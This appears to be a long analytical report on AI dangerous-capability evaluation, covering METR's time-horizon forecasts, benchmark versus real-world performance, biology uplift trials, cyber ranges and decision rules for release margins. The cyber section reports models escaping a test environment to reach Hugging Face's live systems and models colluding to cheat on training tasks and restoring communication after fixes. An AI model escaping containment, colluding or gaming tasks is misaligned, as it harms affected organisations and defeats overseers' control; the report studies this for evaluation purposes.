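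METR could measure its method's error rate if it published a projection with every evaluation, kept the rule fixed, and scored every projection. To show with 95% confidence that a bound holds more than 90% of the time, METR would need it to hold 29 times in a row. With six-month periods that do not overlap, that would take more than 14 years for one developer. Including other developers would shorten the wait, but progress tends to speed up across developers at the same time, so each extra result would add less evidence than an independent one.

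METR could also run the same calculation on its older data, using only the models available at each past date, and check the result against the models that followed. This would add test cases within days. A bound calculated in mid-2024 would be the most informative, because the growth rate was about to change and the data did not yet show it.

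## Whether test results carry over to the real world

METR's upper bound for April 2026 was a time horizon on software tasks. To conclude that OpenAI's models would not be dangerous, METR also had to judge what a model with a 20-hour horizon could do outside the test. METR argued that AI agents rarely perform as well in real settings as on benchmarks, so it treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world ability. For example, agents had solved many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

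METR applied this argument to both dangers it considered. To make AI researchers ten times faster, a model would have to take over nearly all the engineering, because reviewing and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, at least in some areas. To acquire and keep computing resources, a model would have to work reliably while fraud investigators and the police tried to catch it. METR thought agents that still failed half of all 20-hour test tasks were unlikely to do either.

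Developers who rely on benchmarks get a built-in safety margin if the scores overstate what a model can do in the real world. But if the scores understate real-world ability in some area, METR could forecast the time horizon exactly and still reach the wrong conclusion about danger.

### Code that passes the tests but needs more work

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR also times people who are new to the material, so a two-hour horizon covers tasks that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knows the project might finish them faster.

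METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic scoring with human review. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' own programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed those programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions in full, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules. The staff estimated that the four passing submissions needed about 26 minutes of repair each, roughly a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. At that rate, even an agent that worked instantly would make a programmer only about three times as fast.

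Four submissions are too few to establish a rate. Using the same method as for the twenty failed tasks, zero out of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 53%. A larger study in March 2026 found a rate close to that upper limit. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what code a project accepts, to review 296 submissions from five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers also re-reviewed human-written code that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of it. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI submissions that passed the automatic tests.

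METR does not call this a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting might fix many of the faults. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but this evidence largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at their release.

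These results support METR's argument about AI research better than they would support a similar argument about misuse. Maintainers reject code that is verbose or hard to maintain because other people must build on it for years, and a research team has the same concern. But an attacker needs code that works once, and only one of the four passing submissions in the first study had a fault in its main function.

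### Experienced developers with and without AI

METR's other main support was a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

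Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the programmers mainly used, had a time horizon of about an hour at the time. Its benchmark results would have been a poor guide to how much it helped the programmers. But the trial measured how much AI helped experts who already knew their code very well. A less experienced person working on unfamiliar software has more to gain, and Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI tended to help less experienced workers most.

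METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for ten programmers from the original trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. The ranges around these estimates run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, in case METR assigned those tasks to be done without AI. METR therefore thinks the true time saving is probably larger than it measured.

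In its November 2025 argument, METR cited the first trial as evidence that real-world benefits trail benchmark scores. That evidence is much weaker for current models. The measured effects are still far from a tenfold speedup, since even a 38% time saving makes a programmer only 1.6 times as fast. However, the tasks missing from the trial are the ones AI helps with most, and the programmer's example of two hours instead of twenty is a tenfold speedup.

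### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models do extremely well on written biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, reports that experts scored 21.1% on the test's text-only questions. The report describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

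Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use AI models' biology knowledge. They gave 57 people written and computer-based biology problems, some with access to models and some with only the internet. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts who had used only the internet on three of the four tests with expert results. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a model's own score overstated how well these novices did with its help.

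Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked without instruction on tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

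The main outcome was completing all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% range 0.24 to 2.62).

So few people succeeded that the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

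The trial is good evidence against a very large average effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing uplift studies around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. Hong's upper limit of 2.62 is well below that.

A moderate effect is harder to exclude. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. In both cases, the success rate slightly more than doubles with models, which is within the measured range. The forecasters may have been right about how much the models would help, even though they were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed.

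Hong and colleagues calculate that, with such low success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling of the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial like this would produce no significant result about 95% of the time if models had no effect, 64% of the time if they doubled the odds, and 27% of the time if they tripled them. A non-significant result therefore favours no effect over a doubling by only 1.5 to 1, and over a tripling by about 3.5 to 1.

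The intermediate results suggest that models may have helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with models than without. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% without, and they did so about six days sooner. In a longer trial, this early progress might have led to more completed work, or people might have kept failing at the hardest steps.

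### Why the laboratory results were lower

The trial also gives some evidence about what held people back. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual technique better by watching it. The models also often recommended the wrong materials on one task, and novices could not tell that the recommendations were wrong.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of the research groups SecureBio and RAND, later studied the participants' conversations with the models. Their November 2026 paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. It also reported that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. A repeat of the trial with newer models could show a larger effect if bad advice caused much of the failure, but better answers would help less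 if poor technique caused most of it. Even if a model answers a researcher's questions accurately, a novice might not ask the right ones.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They measured the average effect on novices, whereas a developer may worry about an unusually capable user. The trial also does not show whether models help people obtain a laboratory and materials.

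Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 covered some of this other work, but only by having participants write plans for acquiring biological weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues report that participants with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without it. Anthropic took the trial into account when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to the model. The gains for two other models, 1.7-fold for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5-fold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were not statistically significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues could not find a sample size. An earlier Anthropic trial of the same kind found a significant 2.1-fold gain for 3.7 Sonnet, so the results for that model differed more between the two trials than the results for 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 did within the later one.

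| Study | What people did | Effect of having AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Written and computer-based problems | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Study reported by CSIS | Wrote a laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one | Not given |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Wrote an acquisition plan | 2.5 times the score | Not given |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled | Laboratory tasks | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |
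| Hong and colleagues, main outcome | Three central laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The ranges for the written problems and the laboratory tasks do not quite overlap. But the rows measure different things, and a change in odds can look much larger than the change in success rate. If 20% of people could write a feasible protocol without AI, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to 54%, or 2.7 times as many people. Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, lists it as having eight participants and no evidence of uplift. A trial that small could have detected only a very large effect.

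### Simulated networks and live ones

Cyber evaluators can imitate the real target much more closely, since a practice network can run the same software as an office. AISI measures progress on The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, by how many steps of the attack a model completes. A simulation with a planned series of steps has at least one route that works, but a real company's network may not.

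The most important missing element in many simulations, including OpenAI's Cyber Range, is a security team that fights back. Even a small chance of detection at each step can greatly reduce the success rate of a long attack. If a model completes a 20-step simulated attack 60% of the time, and real defenders would have a 5% chance of stopping it at each step, its success rate would fall to about 21.5%. A simulation could also make the attack too hard, because a real network may contain forgotten machines and careless users that the designers didn't think to include.

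Events in 2026 gave some evidence from outside the simulations. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, models under test reached Hugging Face's live systems. CSIS adds that developers have since found other leading models escaping from controlled cyber evaluations. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had a warning some weeks before the incident, when models in training worked together to cheat on tasks. The company fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the models found a way to communicate again within days.

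These incidents count strongly against using METR's argument as a general rule. OpenAI's staff relied on the test environment to contain the models, in effect judging that they could not get out, and were wrong. The models also worked together, whereas most evaluations test one agent at a time. A single agent's score doesn't put an upper limit on what a group can do.

Evaluators can't estimate from these incidents how often such attacks succeed, because they don't know how many times models tried to break out or attack a real system and failed. A few successes could come from a few attempts or from a great many. METR could therefore still be right that agents do worse, on average, against real systems than against simulated ones.

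Hacking may also differ from the work METR had in mind, because an intruder can fail repeatedly as long as nobody notices. In other work, one bad decision can ruin a party or a vending-machine business, and somebody else has to repair an agent's poor code. METR's argument is more convincing for what comes after a break-in. CSIS reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 logged events after the attack, so the models had left an extensive trail. A model trying to keep stolen computing resources for months would have to avoid leaving such a trail or withstand the defenders' response.

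If evaluators treated a break-out like this as ordinary cheating and deleted the run, they would lose some of their best evidence of what the model can do against real systems.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Since developers cannot run a large human trial for every model, Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating uplift from benchmarks. They would use a regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best turn one set of numbers into another:

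U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

U is the uplift researchers measured for a model in a human trial, each B is the model's score on a benchmark, and each β is that benchmark's weight. After fitting the weights to older models, a developer could predict a new model's uplift from its scores within days. It would run a human trial only as an occasional check or when the prediction crossed a threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues expect each danger to need its own benchmarks, such as graduate-level biology questions for biological risk and hacking exercises for cyber risk.

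Researchers do not yet have the data to fit this equation. They would need trials of many models, all with the same task, similar participants and the same comparison group. Anthropic's acquisition-plan trial gives figures for three models. Almost any three benchmarks would fit those results perfectly, even if they had nothing to do with uplift, and no data would be left to test the prediction.

The largest studies, by Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, cannot fill the gap because they let participants switch between models from several companies, as real users can. Their results therefore cannot be matched to any one model's benchmark scores. Most other studies used different tasks. The equation also cannot use the infinite ratios that result when nobody in the comparison group succeeds.

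Each trial would also need to be precise. With a 6% success rate, as in the laboratory trial, narrowing the 95% range to a factor of 1.5 in either direction would take about 730 people in each group, nearly ten times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and would add just one model to the regression. Researchers could measure uplift on written tasks for much less money, but the equation would then predict only written uplift, and they still wouldn't know how well that carries over to the laboratory.

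Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing that step separately, by checking whether uplift on a proxy task predicts uplift on the task of concern. They would accept a minimum correlation of 0.25, at which the proxy explains only about 6% of the variation. They also propose scoring how similar the two tasks are and using the score to predict whether the proxy is valid. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that it is. However, the example uses invented weights, which would give even a proxy with no similarity a 68% chance of being valid. Researchers would have to estimate real weights from pairs of tasks where they had measured uplift on both, and they cannot measure it on the most harmful tasks.

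Even a well-fitted equation would be predicting beyond its data when a new model scored higher than all the old ones. It could still help with small updates to a model that researchers had recently tested, which is the use Vaccaro and colleagues have in mind.

### Which way to correct a score

Evaluators have good reason to lower a software benchmark score when the work must satisfy other people. METR measured a correction of about half for models released up to late 2025. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much the 2026 models speed up experienced programmers, and one will be harder to get because these programmers are reluctant to work without AI.

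Novices in a biology laboratory got less benefit from mid-2025 models than written tests suggested. Lowering the estimate for a 2026 model by the same amount would mean assuming that its advice is no better. Hong and colleagues' trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists. CSIS thinks that AI could strengthen what a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider can already do, and such people are more able than novices to notice a wrong answer. No trial described here measured how much a model helps them with a complete project.

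In cybersecurity, at least one developer underestimated what its models could do against real systems, so it is hard to defend lowering risk estimates on the grounds that the real world is messier than a test. Evaluators could safely measure part of the remaining uncertainty by comparing results on simulated networks with and without active defenders. They have no comparable evidence on how long a model could keep control of computing resources while people tried to shut it down, because a realistic test would involve letting the model try to do this.

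## How unequal costs of error should set the margin

Even after evaluators carefully correct a score, they are left with a range of possible capabilities, and the developer must decide how high in that range to plan for. Two calculations show how that choice depends on how bad a miss would be compared with a false alarm.

### When to hold a model back

Suppose a developer can either release a model or hold it back. Call the probability that the model is dangerous p, the cost of a miss M and the cost of a false alarm F. Releasing the model costs p × M on average, and holding it back costs (1 − p) × F. Holding back is therefore cheaper when

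p > F / (F + M)

M covers only the harm that holding back would prevent. If another company is about to publish an equally dangerous model, M may be much smaller than the total harm.

After the twenty failures in the earlier example, the forecaster estimated an 11% chance that the model exceeded the developer's 10% threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should hold the model back when that chance is above 10%, as it is here. A twenty-first failure would lower the chance to 9.8% and reverse the decision.

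| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Hold back if the probability of danger exceeds | Failures in a row needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15 |
| 9 | 10% | 21 |
| 39 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 99 | 1% | 43 |

Raising the cost ratio elevenfold, from 9 to 99, only about doubles the number of failures needed, provided the evaluators trust their set-up. In the earlier example with a 10% chance that the set-up hid the ability, no number of failures could bring the probability of danger below about 0.5%. A developer who thought a miss more than about 190 times as costly as a false alarm could not justify a release by running more of the same tests.

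Kaur applies the same rule to a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is dangerous. If a dangerous model causes harm once in a hundred uses, the regulator needs at least 915 trials without harm. If it causes harm once in a thousand uses, the regulator needs 9,204, and for once in ten thousand, 92,097. Kaur considers 915 trials comfortably within reach of current practice and 92,097 out of reach. These figures match the number of trials needed to tell a dangerous model from one that causes harm half as often. Telling it from one that never causes harm would take about half as many.

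The rule does not inherently favour caution. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of offers. In its main results, a false negative costs half as much as a false positive, which puts the cut-off at 67%. The paper also tests cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, so readers who disagree about the costs can find the result for their own ratio. AI developers could likewise publish their release decisions for a range of cost ratios.

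### How large a margin to leave

Some decisions need a number instead of a yes or no, such as the time horizon for which a developer builds its safeguards. Suppose the developer plans for a figure that turns out too low, and each unit of shortfall costs M. If the figure turns out too high, each unit of excess costs F. Raising the figure slightly saves M if the truth lies above it and wastes F if the truth lies below. The developer should keep raising it until the two balance. If q is the probability that the truth lies below the figure, they balance when (1 − q) × M = q × F, which gives

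q = M / (M + F)

The developer should therefore plan for that percentile of its forecast. Shops can use the same rule to decide how much perishable stock to order.

For example, a forecast might have a median time horizon of 5 hours and a standard deviation of one doubling, so the horizon has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 2.5 and 10 hours.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Percentile | Time horizon to plan for |
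|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 5 hours |
| 4 | 80th | 9 hours |
| 9 | 90th | 12 hours |
| 39 | 97.5th | 19.5 hours |
| 99 | 99th | 25 hours |

METR's projection for OpenAI's models used the 97.5th percentile, which suits someone who considers underestimating a capability 39 times as bad as overestimating it, though METR did not choose the percentile on that basis. Someone who considers underestimating only nine times as bad should find the projection too pessimistic.

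The width of the forecast affects the margin as much as the cost ratio does. If better evidence halved the standard deviation, the 97.5th percentile would fall from 19.5 hours to just under 10, which is lower than the 90th percentile of the original forecast. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends smaller safety buffers where measurement error is smaller and larger ones in the tiers where the harm would be worse.

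The percentile rule can also show which error costs a forecasting method suits. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. Their method for forecasting rare failures underestimated 34% of the time, so it suits someone who considers a miss about twice as costly as a false alarm. Their log-normal baseline underestimated 72% of the time, which suits someone who considers a false alarm about two and a half times as costly as a miss.

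Costs rarely grow in exact proportion to the error. If a shortfall of four hours is more than twice as bad as one of two hours, the developer should plan for a higher percentile. If nothing bad happens until the model crosses a particular line, the yes-or-no rule applies instead. Suppose that line is at 15 hours. The example forecast gives a 5.6% chance that the model is over it, so the developer should release at a cost ratio of 9 to 1 and hold back at 39 to 1. This agrees with the table, where 15 hours lies between the figures for those two ratios.

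### Caution applied several times

An evaluator often has to multiply several uncertain factors, such as the gain from better elicitation, the growth until the next test and the effect of real-world conditions. Choosing a cautious value for each can make the combined estimate far more cautious than intended. Suppose there are three independent factors, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. The 97.5th percentile of each is 3.9 times its median, and multiplying these three values gives 59 times the median of the product. The 97.5th percentile of the product is only 10.5 times its median, because all three factors are unlikely to be so high at once.

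| Number of factors | Each factor at its 97.5th percentile | 97.5th percentile of the product | Chance of exceeding the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 times the median | 3.9 times | 1 in 40 |
| 2 | 15 times | 6.8 times | 1 in 360 |
| 3 | 59 times | 10.5 times | 1 in 2,900 |
| 5 | 890 times | 21 times | 1 in 170,000 |

If an evaluator considers a miss 39 times as bad as a false alarm, she should plan for the 97.5th percentile of the final estimate. But if she multiplies three factors and sets each at its own 97.5th percentile, she is acting as if a miss were 2,900 times as bad. To reach the 97.5th percentile for the product, she would need to set each factor at about its 87th percentile. Margins can also compound this way when an evaluator, a risk team and a senior manager each add one without knowing that the others have, even if none of them is especially cautious.

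Multiplying cautious values overstates the worst case by less when the factors tend to be high together. For example, a new agent framework might both widen the elicitation gap and speed up progress. If each pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5, the 97.5th percentile of the product of three is 28 times the median, and if they are perfectly correlated, it is the full 59 times. An evaluator who multiplies cautious values is therefore assuming that all the factors will be high together, and she should defend that assumption openly. Simulating the factors jointly and taking one percentile at the end avoids the problem. METR did this for its starting horizon and growth rate, although it then added a 60-day allowance.

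### How a significance test favours one error

Evaluators can also build a cost ratio into their work without noticing, through the statistical test they choose. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

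OpenAI reached that second conclusion after applying a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. This reduces the risk of reporting a result that arose by chance. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the correction unnecessary. He argued that researchers use it when they test many possible effects with no prior idea of which is real, whereas this study tested only whether the model makes people more accurate. He also objected that groups of 25 were very small and that a non-significant result cannot prove safety. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also thought OpenAI's conclusion might overstate its results.

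Some of Marcus's other points are weaker. On one task, four of the 25 experts with the model reached a high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17% of the time. He also compared the experts' improvement on all five tasks to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the model group happened to include better biologists, it would tend to lead on every one.

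A hypothetical trial shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose a dangerous model raises people's scores by half a standard deviation, a safe one has no effect, and the two are equally likely. Researchers compare 25 people who have access to the model with 25 who don't. Missing a dangerous model does 9 units of harm, and a false alarm does 1.

| Raise the alarm if | False alarms among safe models | Misses among dangerous models | Average cost |
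|---|---|---|---|
| p-value below 0.001 | 0.1% | 92% | 4.1 |
| p-value below 0.05 | 5% | 46% | 2.1 |
| p-value below 0.2 | 20% | 18% | 0.9 |
| The model group scores higher at all | 50% | 4% | 0.4 |

The first row uses the threshold that a Bonferroni correction would require for fifty comparisons, which is how many OpenAI had with five measures, five tasks and two groups. This strictest test has the highest cost because it avoids false alarms by missing more real effects, which is the more serious error. Raising the alarm every time, without running a trial, would have a cost of 0.5. Even the best rule in the table barely improves on that, so a study this small can hardly reassure anyone who accepts these costs.

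OpenAI acknowledged most of this. It wrote that common statistical methods guard mainly against false positives, while in tests of model risk a false negative may do far more harm. It also said that nobody yet knew how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. The lack of a threshold is harder to fix than the correction. A significance test checks whether there is any effect, but a developer needs the probability that the effect is large enough to matter. The trial may also have understated how much the model could affect the students, because only the experts received a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

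### Releases that can be undone

The harm from a miss depends on what the developer can do after discovering it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add filters or withdraw it. Suppose this would prevent 80% of the harm. A miss that would have been 39 times as bad as a false alarm is then only 7.8 times as bad, and the probability of danger at which the company should hold the model back rises from 2.5% to 11%.

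Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, removes this option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall the model after that, and that users can strip out its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. Withdrawing a hosted model also does little about copies that thieves have already taken or that the model has already made of itself elsewhere.

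A false alarm is usually easier to reverse than a missed danger, because the developer can release the model later. The developer can also restrict access instead of withholding the model entirely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from cyberattacks under several levels of access. In its June 2026 calculation, the estimated harm from public access to the most advanced models exceeded the proposed limit even with strong safeguards, and only use inside the company was clearly below it. Access for vetted customers could meet the limit if independent audits confirmed that identity checks, monitoring and protection against theft worked well. The paper describes its dollar figures as illustrative and recommends replacing them with historical data and audit results, so its comparison of the options is more useful than its conclusion about any one of them.

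### Who pays for each error

The calculations so far add up costs as if one person bore them all. An AI company loses revenue from a false alarm, but people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a miss. If society's cost ratio is 39 to 1 and a company bears the whole cost of a false alarm but a tenth of the cost of a miss, the company's own ratio is 3.9 to 1. Even if it judged the evidence correctly, it would release any model with less than a 20% chance of being dangerous, while society would want to withhold any model whose chance was above 2.5%.

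But false alarms also harm users, and a company may undervalue that harm too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines this problem for models with published weights. It notes that a release can narrow the gap between well-funded groups and those with fewer resources while raising the total amount of dangerous capability. It proposes that a release decision list each affected group and its estimated chance of getting the capability with and without the release. If determined attackers would get it anyway, withholding the model mainly delays other people. The decision should also specify what evidence would reopen it.

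Caputo and colleagues think that governments and public deliberation should determine how much risk is acceptable, because companies should not dictate how much risk society bears. Under the two rules, a public body would therefore set the ratio of M to F, and evaluators would supply the probabilities. Rudner's objection that evaluators also make value judgements would still apply, but the most consequential judgement would be made openly.

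### Many decisions in a row

A developer that releases 20 models, each with a 2.5% chance of being dangerous, has a 40% chance of releasing at least one dangerous model. If the costs simply add up, this is not a reason for a stricter rule, because the rule already minimises the average cost of each decision and therefore the average total cost.

The number of releases matters when one miss could do irreparable damage, because M, the cost of a miss, must then include everything that later releases would have contributed. A government might prefer to limit the total risk. To keep the chance of at least one dangerous release below 10% over 20 models, it would have to allow at most a 0.5% chance for each model, which corresponds to a cost ratio of about 190 to 1. Caputo and colleagues observe that society accepts the risk from all companies together, so the 20 models should include those of every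 leading developer. A company that knows only its own plans therefore cannot work out its share.

### Waiting for a better test

In the example of the twenty failures, with an 11% chance of danger and a cost ratio of 9 to 1, holding the model back costs 0.89 F on average and releasing it costs 0.98 F. Suppose a further test would flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the developer follows its result, the average cost falls to about 0.19 F. The test is therefore worth running if its total cost, including the cost of holding the model back until the result arrives, is less than 0.70 F. It would be worth much less if the developer were already nearly certain that the model was dangerous, or that it was safe, because the result would rarely change the decision.

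The value of waiting also depends on what happens meanwhile. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled testing as models become more dangerous. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and take the highest level that any test has revealed as the estimate. The tests have a detection rate k at each level, and a higher rate makes it more likely that they reveal the model's true level. If the rate is constant from the danger line y* up to the model's true level y, the chance that no test has yet revealed the crossing is

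e^(−k(y − y*))

The paper compares a strong set of tests with one whose detection rate is a quarter as high. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the paper's results. The danger line is at level 5, and models gain one level at each step.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps |
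| Strong, but very weak above level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak, but very weak above level 6 | 41% | 1.3 steps |

The delay looks shorter in the last row than in the second only because it excludes crossings that the tests never detect. Tests that stop just above the danger line are therefore risky even if they are good up to that point. Bova and colleagues also tried putting most of the effort above the line. The tests then gave little sign that models were approaching it, so a government would have had no time to prepare. The researchers recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level and tests of more severe dangers.

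Their model also gives a direct way to set a margin. With a constant detection rate, the amount by which the tests understate the danger follows an exponential distribution with an average of about 1/k. Applying the percentile rule to it gives

margin = ln(1 + M/F) / k

With the strong tests, the margin must be 1.2 levels at a ratio of 9:1 and 1.8 at 39:1. With the weak tests, it must be 4.6 and 7.4. Since the danger line is five levels above zero, a developer with the weak tests and a 39:1 ratio would have to act before its models showed any danger. Improving the tests fourfold cuts the margin by three quarters, while lowering the ratio from 39:1 to 9:1 cuts it by little more than a third.

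Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and were unable to estimate k for real evaluations. They also assume that tests never overstate the danger, which may make a margin look more necessary than it is. Still, they give a good reason not to put off building tests, since a later start leaves less time to reach the same detection rate and less information about how fast the danger is growing. They expect competition to shorten the time for testing and deadlines to tempt developers to dismiss early warnings as false alarms.

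A delay can have benefits besides better information. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory model of AI releases, finds that public release sets off a race, while a temporary gap in capability improves welfare. However, the researchers could not observe how much a developer loses by delaying, so they tried a range of values, and they used a panel of AI models to estimate capabilities.

### Choosing without a probability

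Both rules need a probability of danger, and sometimes nobody can give one that others accept. Decision theorists have proposed rules that don't need one. In an invented example that shows how these rules differ, the developer expects some harm even if it holds back a dangerous model, because a competitor may release a similar one.

| Option | Cost if the model is safe | Cost if it is dangerous | Largest regret |
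|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 0 | 90 | 70 |
| Release with safeguards | 3 | 28 | 8 |
| Hold back | 10 | 20 | 10 |

*Precaution*, in its strictest form, means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, the minimax rule that Jeffrey considered. Under this rule the developer holds the model back, because a worst outcome of 20 is better than one of 28 or 90. The main objection is that the developer would have to hold it back even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. The rule also depends on which disasters people list. If a delay could leave hospitals without a defence against some other attack, holding back might have the worst outcome of all. Milder forms of precaution, such as the recital in the EU code, ask companies to take a threat seriously before the evidence is complete. Companies can do that and still weigh costs and probabilities.

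*Minimax regret* compares each option's cost with the lowest cost available in the same situation, and the difference is the regret. If the model is dangerous, releasing it with safeguards costs 28 and holding it back costs 20, so the release has a regret of 8. The developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, here the release with safeguards. Regret excludes harm the developer could not have prevented. But adding an option can change how the others rank, even if the developer does not choose it. Suppose the developer could also propose an industry-wide halt, which would cost 25 if the model is safe and 5 if it is dangerous. The largest regret becomes 23 for the release with safeguards, 15 for holding back and 25 for the halt. The developer now holds the model back, although the costs of the original options have not changed.

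Calculating *expected cost* requires a probability, and critics object that inventing one makes a guess look like a calculation. But the developer may not need an exact figure. In this example, public release has the lowest expected cost if the probability is below 4.6%, holding back has the lowest above 47%, and the release with safeguards has the lowest in between. Experts who disagree about whether the probability is 5% or 40% should still make the same choice.

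If their estimates run from 1% to 20%, they disagree about the decision too. The developer could compare the options at the least favourable probability in that range. At 20%, the average loss is 18 for public release, 12 for holding back and 8 for the release with safeguards. This rule keeps some of the caution of minimax without letting a one-in-a-billion possibility determine the decision, although someone still has to justify the range. For most releases it seems to be the most workable of these rules, since a developer can rarely give one credible probability but can often rule out the extremes.

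### Acting early and waiting for evidence

Governments face a similar choice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that early-warning systems could ease the dilemma by tying specific measures to new evidence of risk. Some developers' frameworks work this way.

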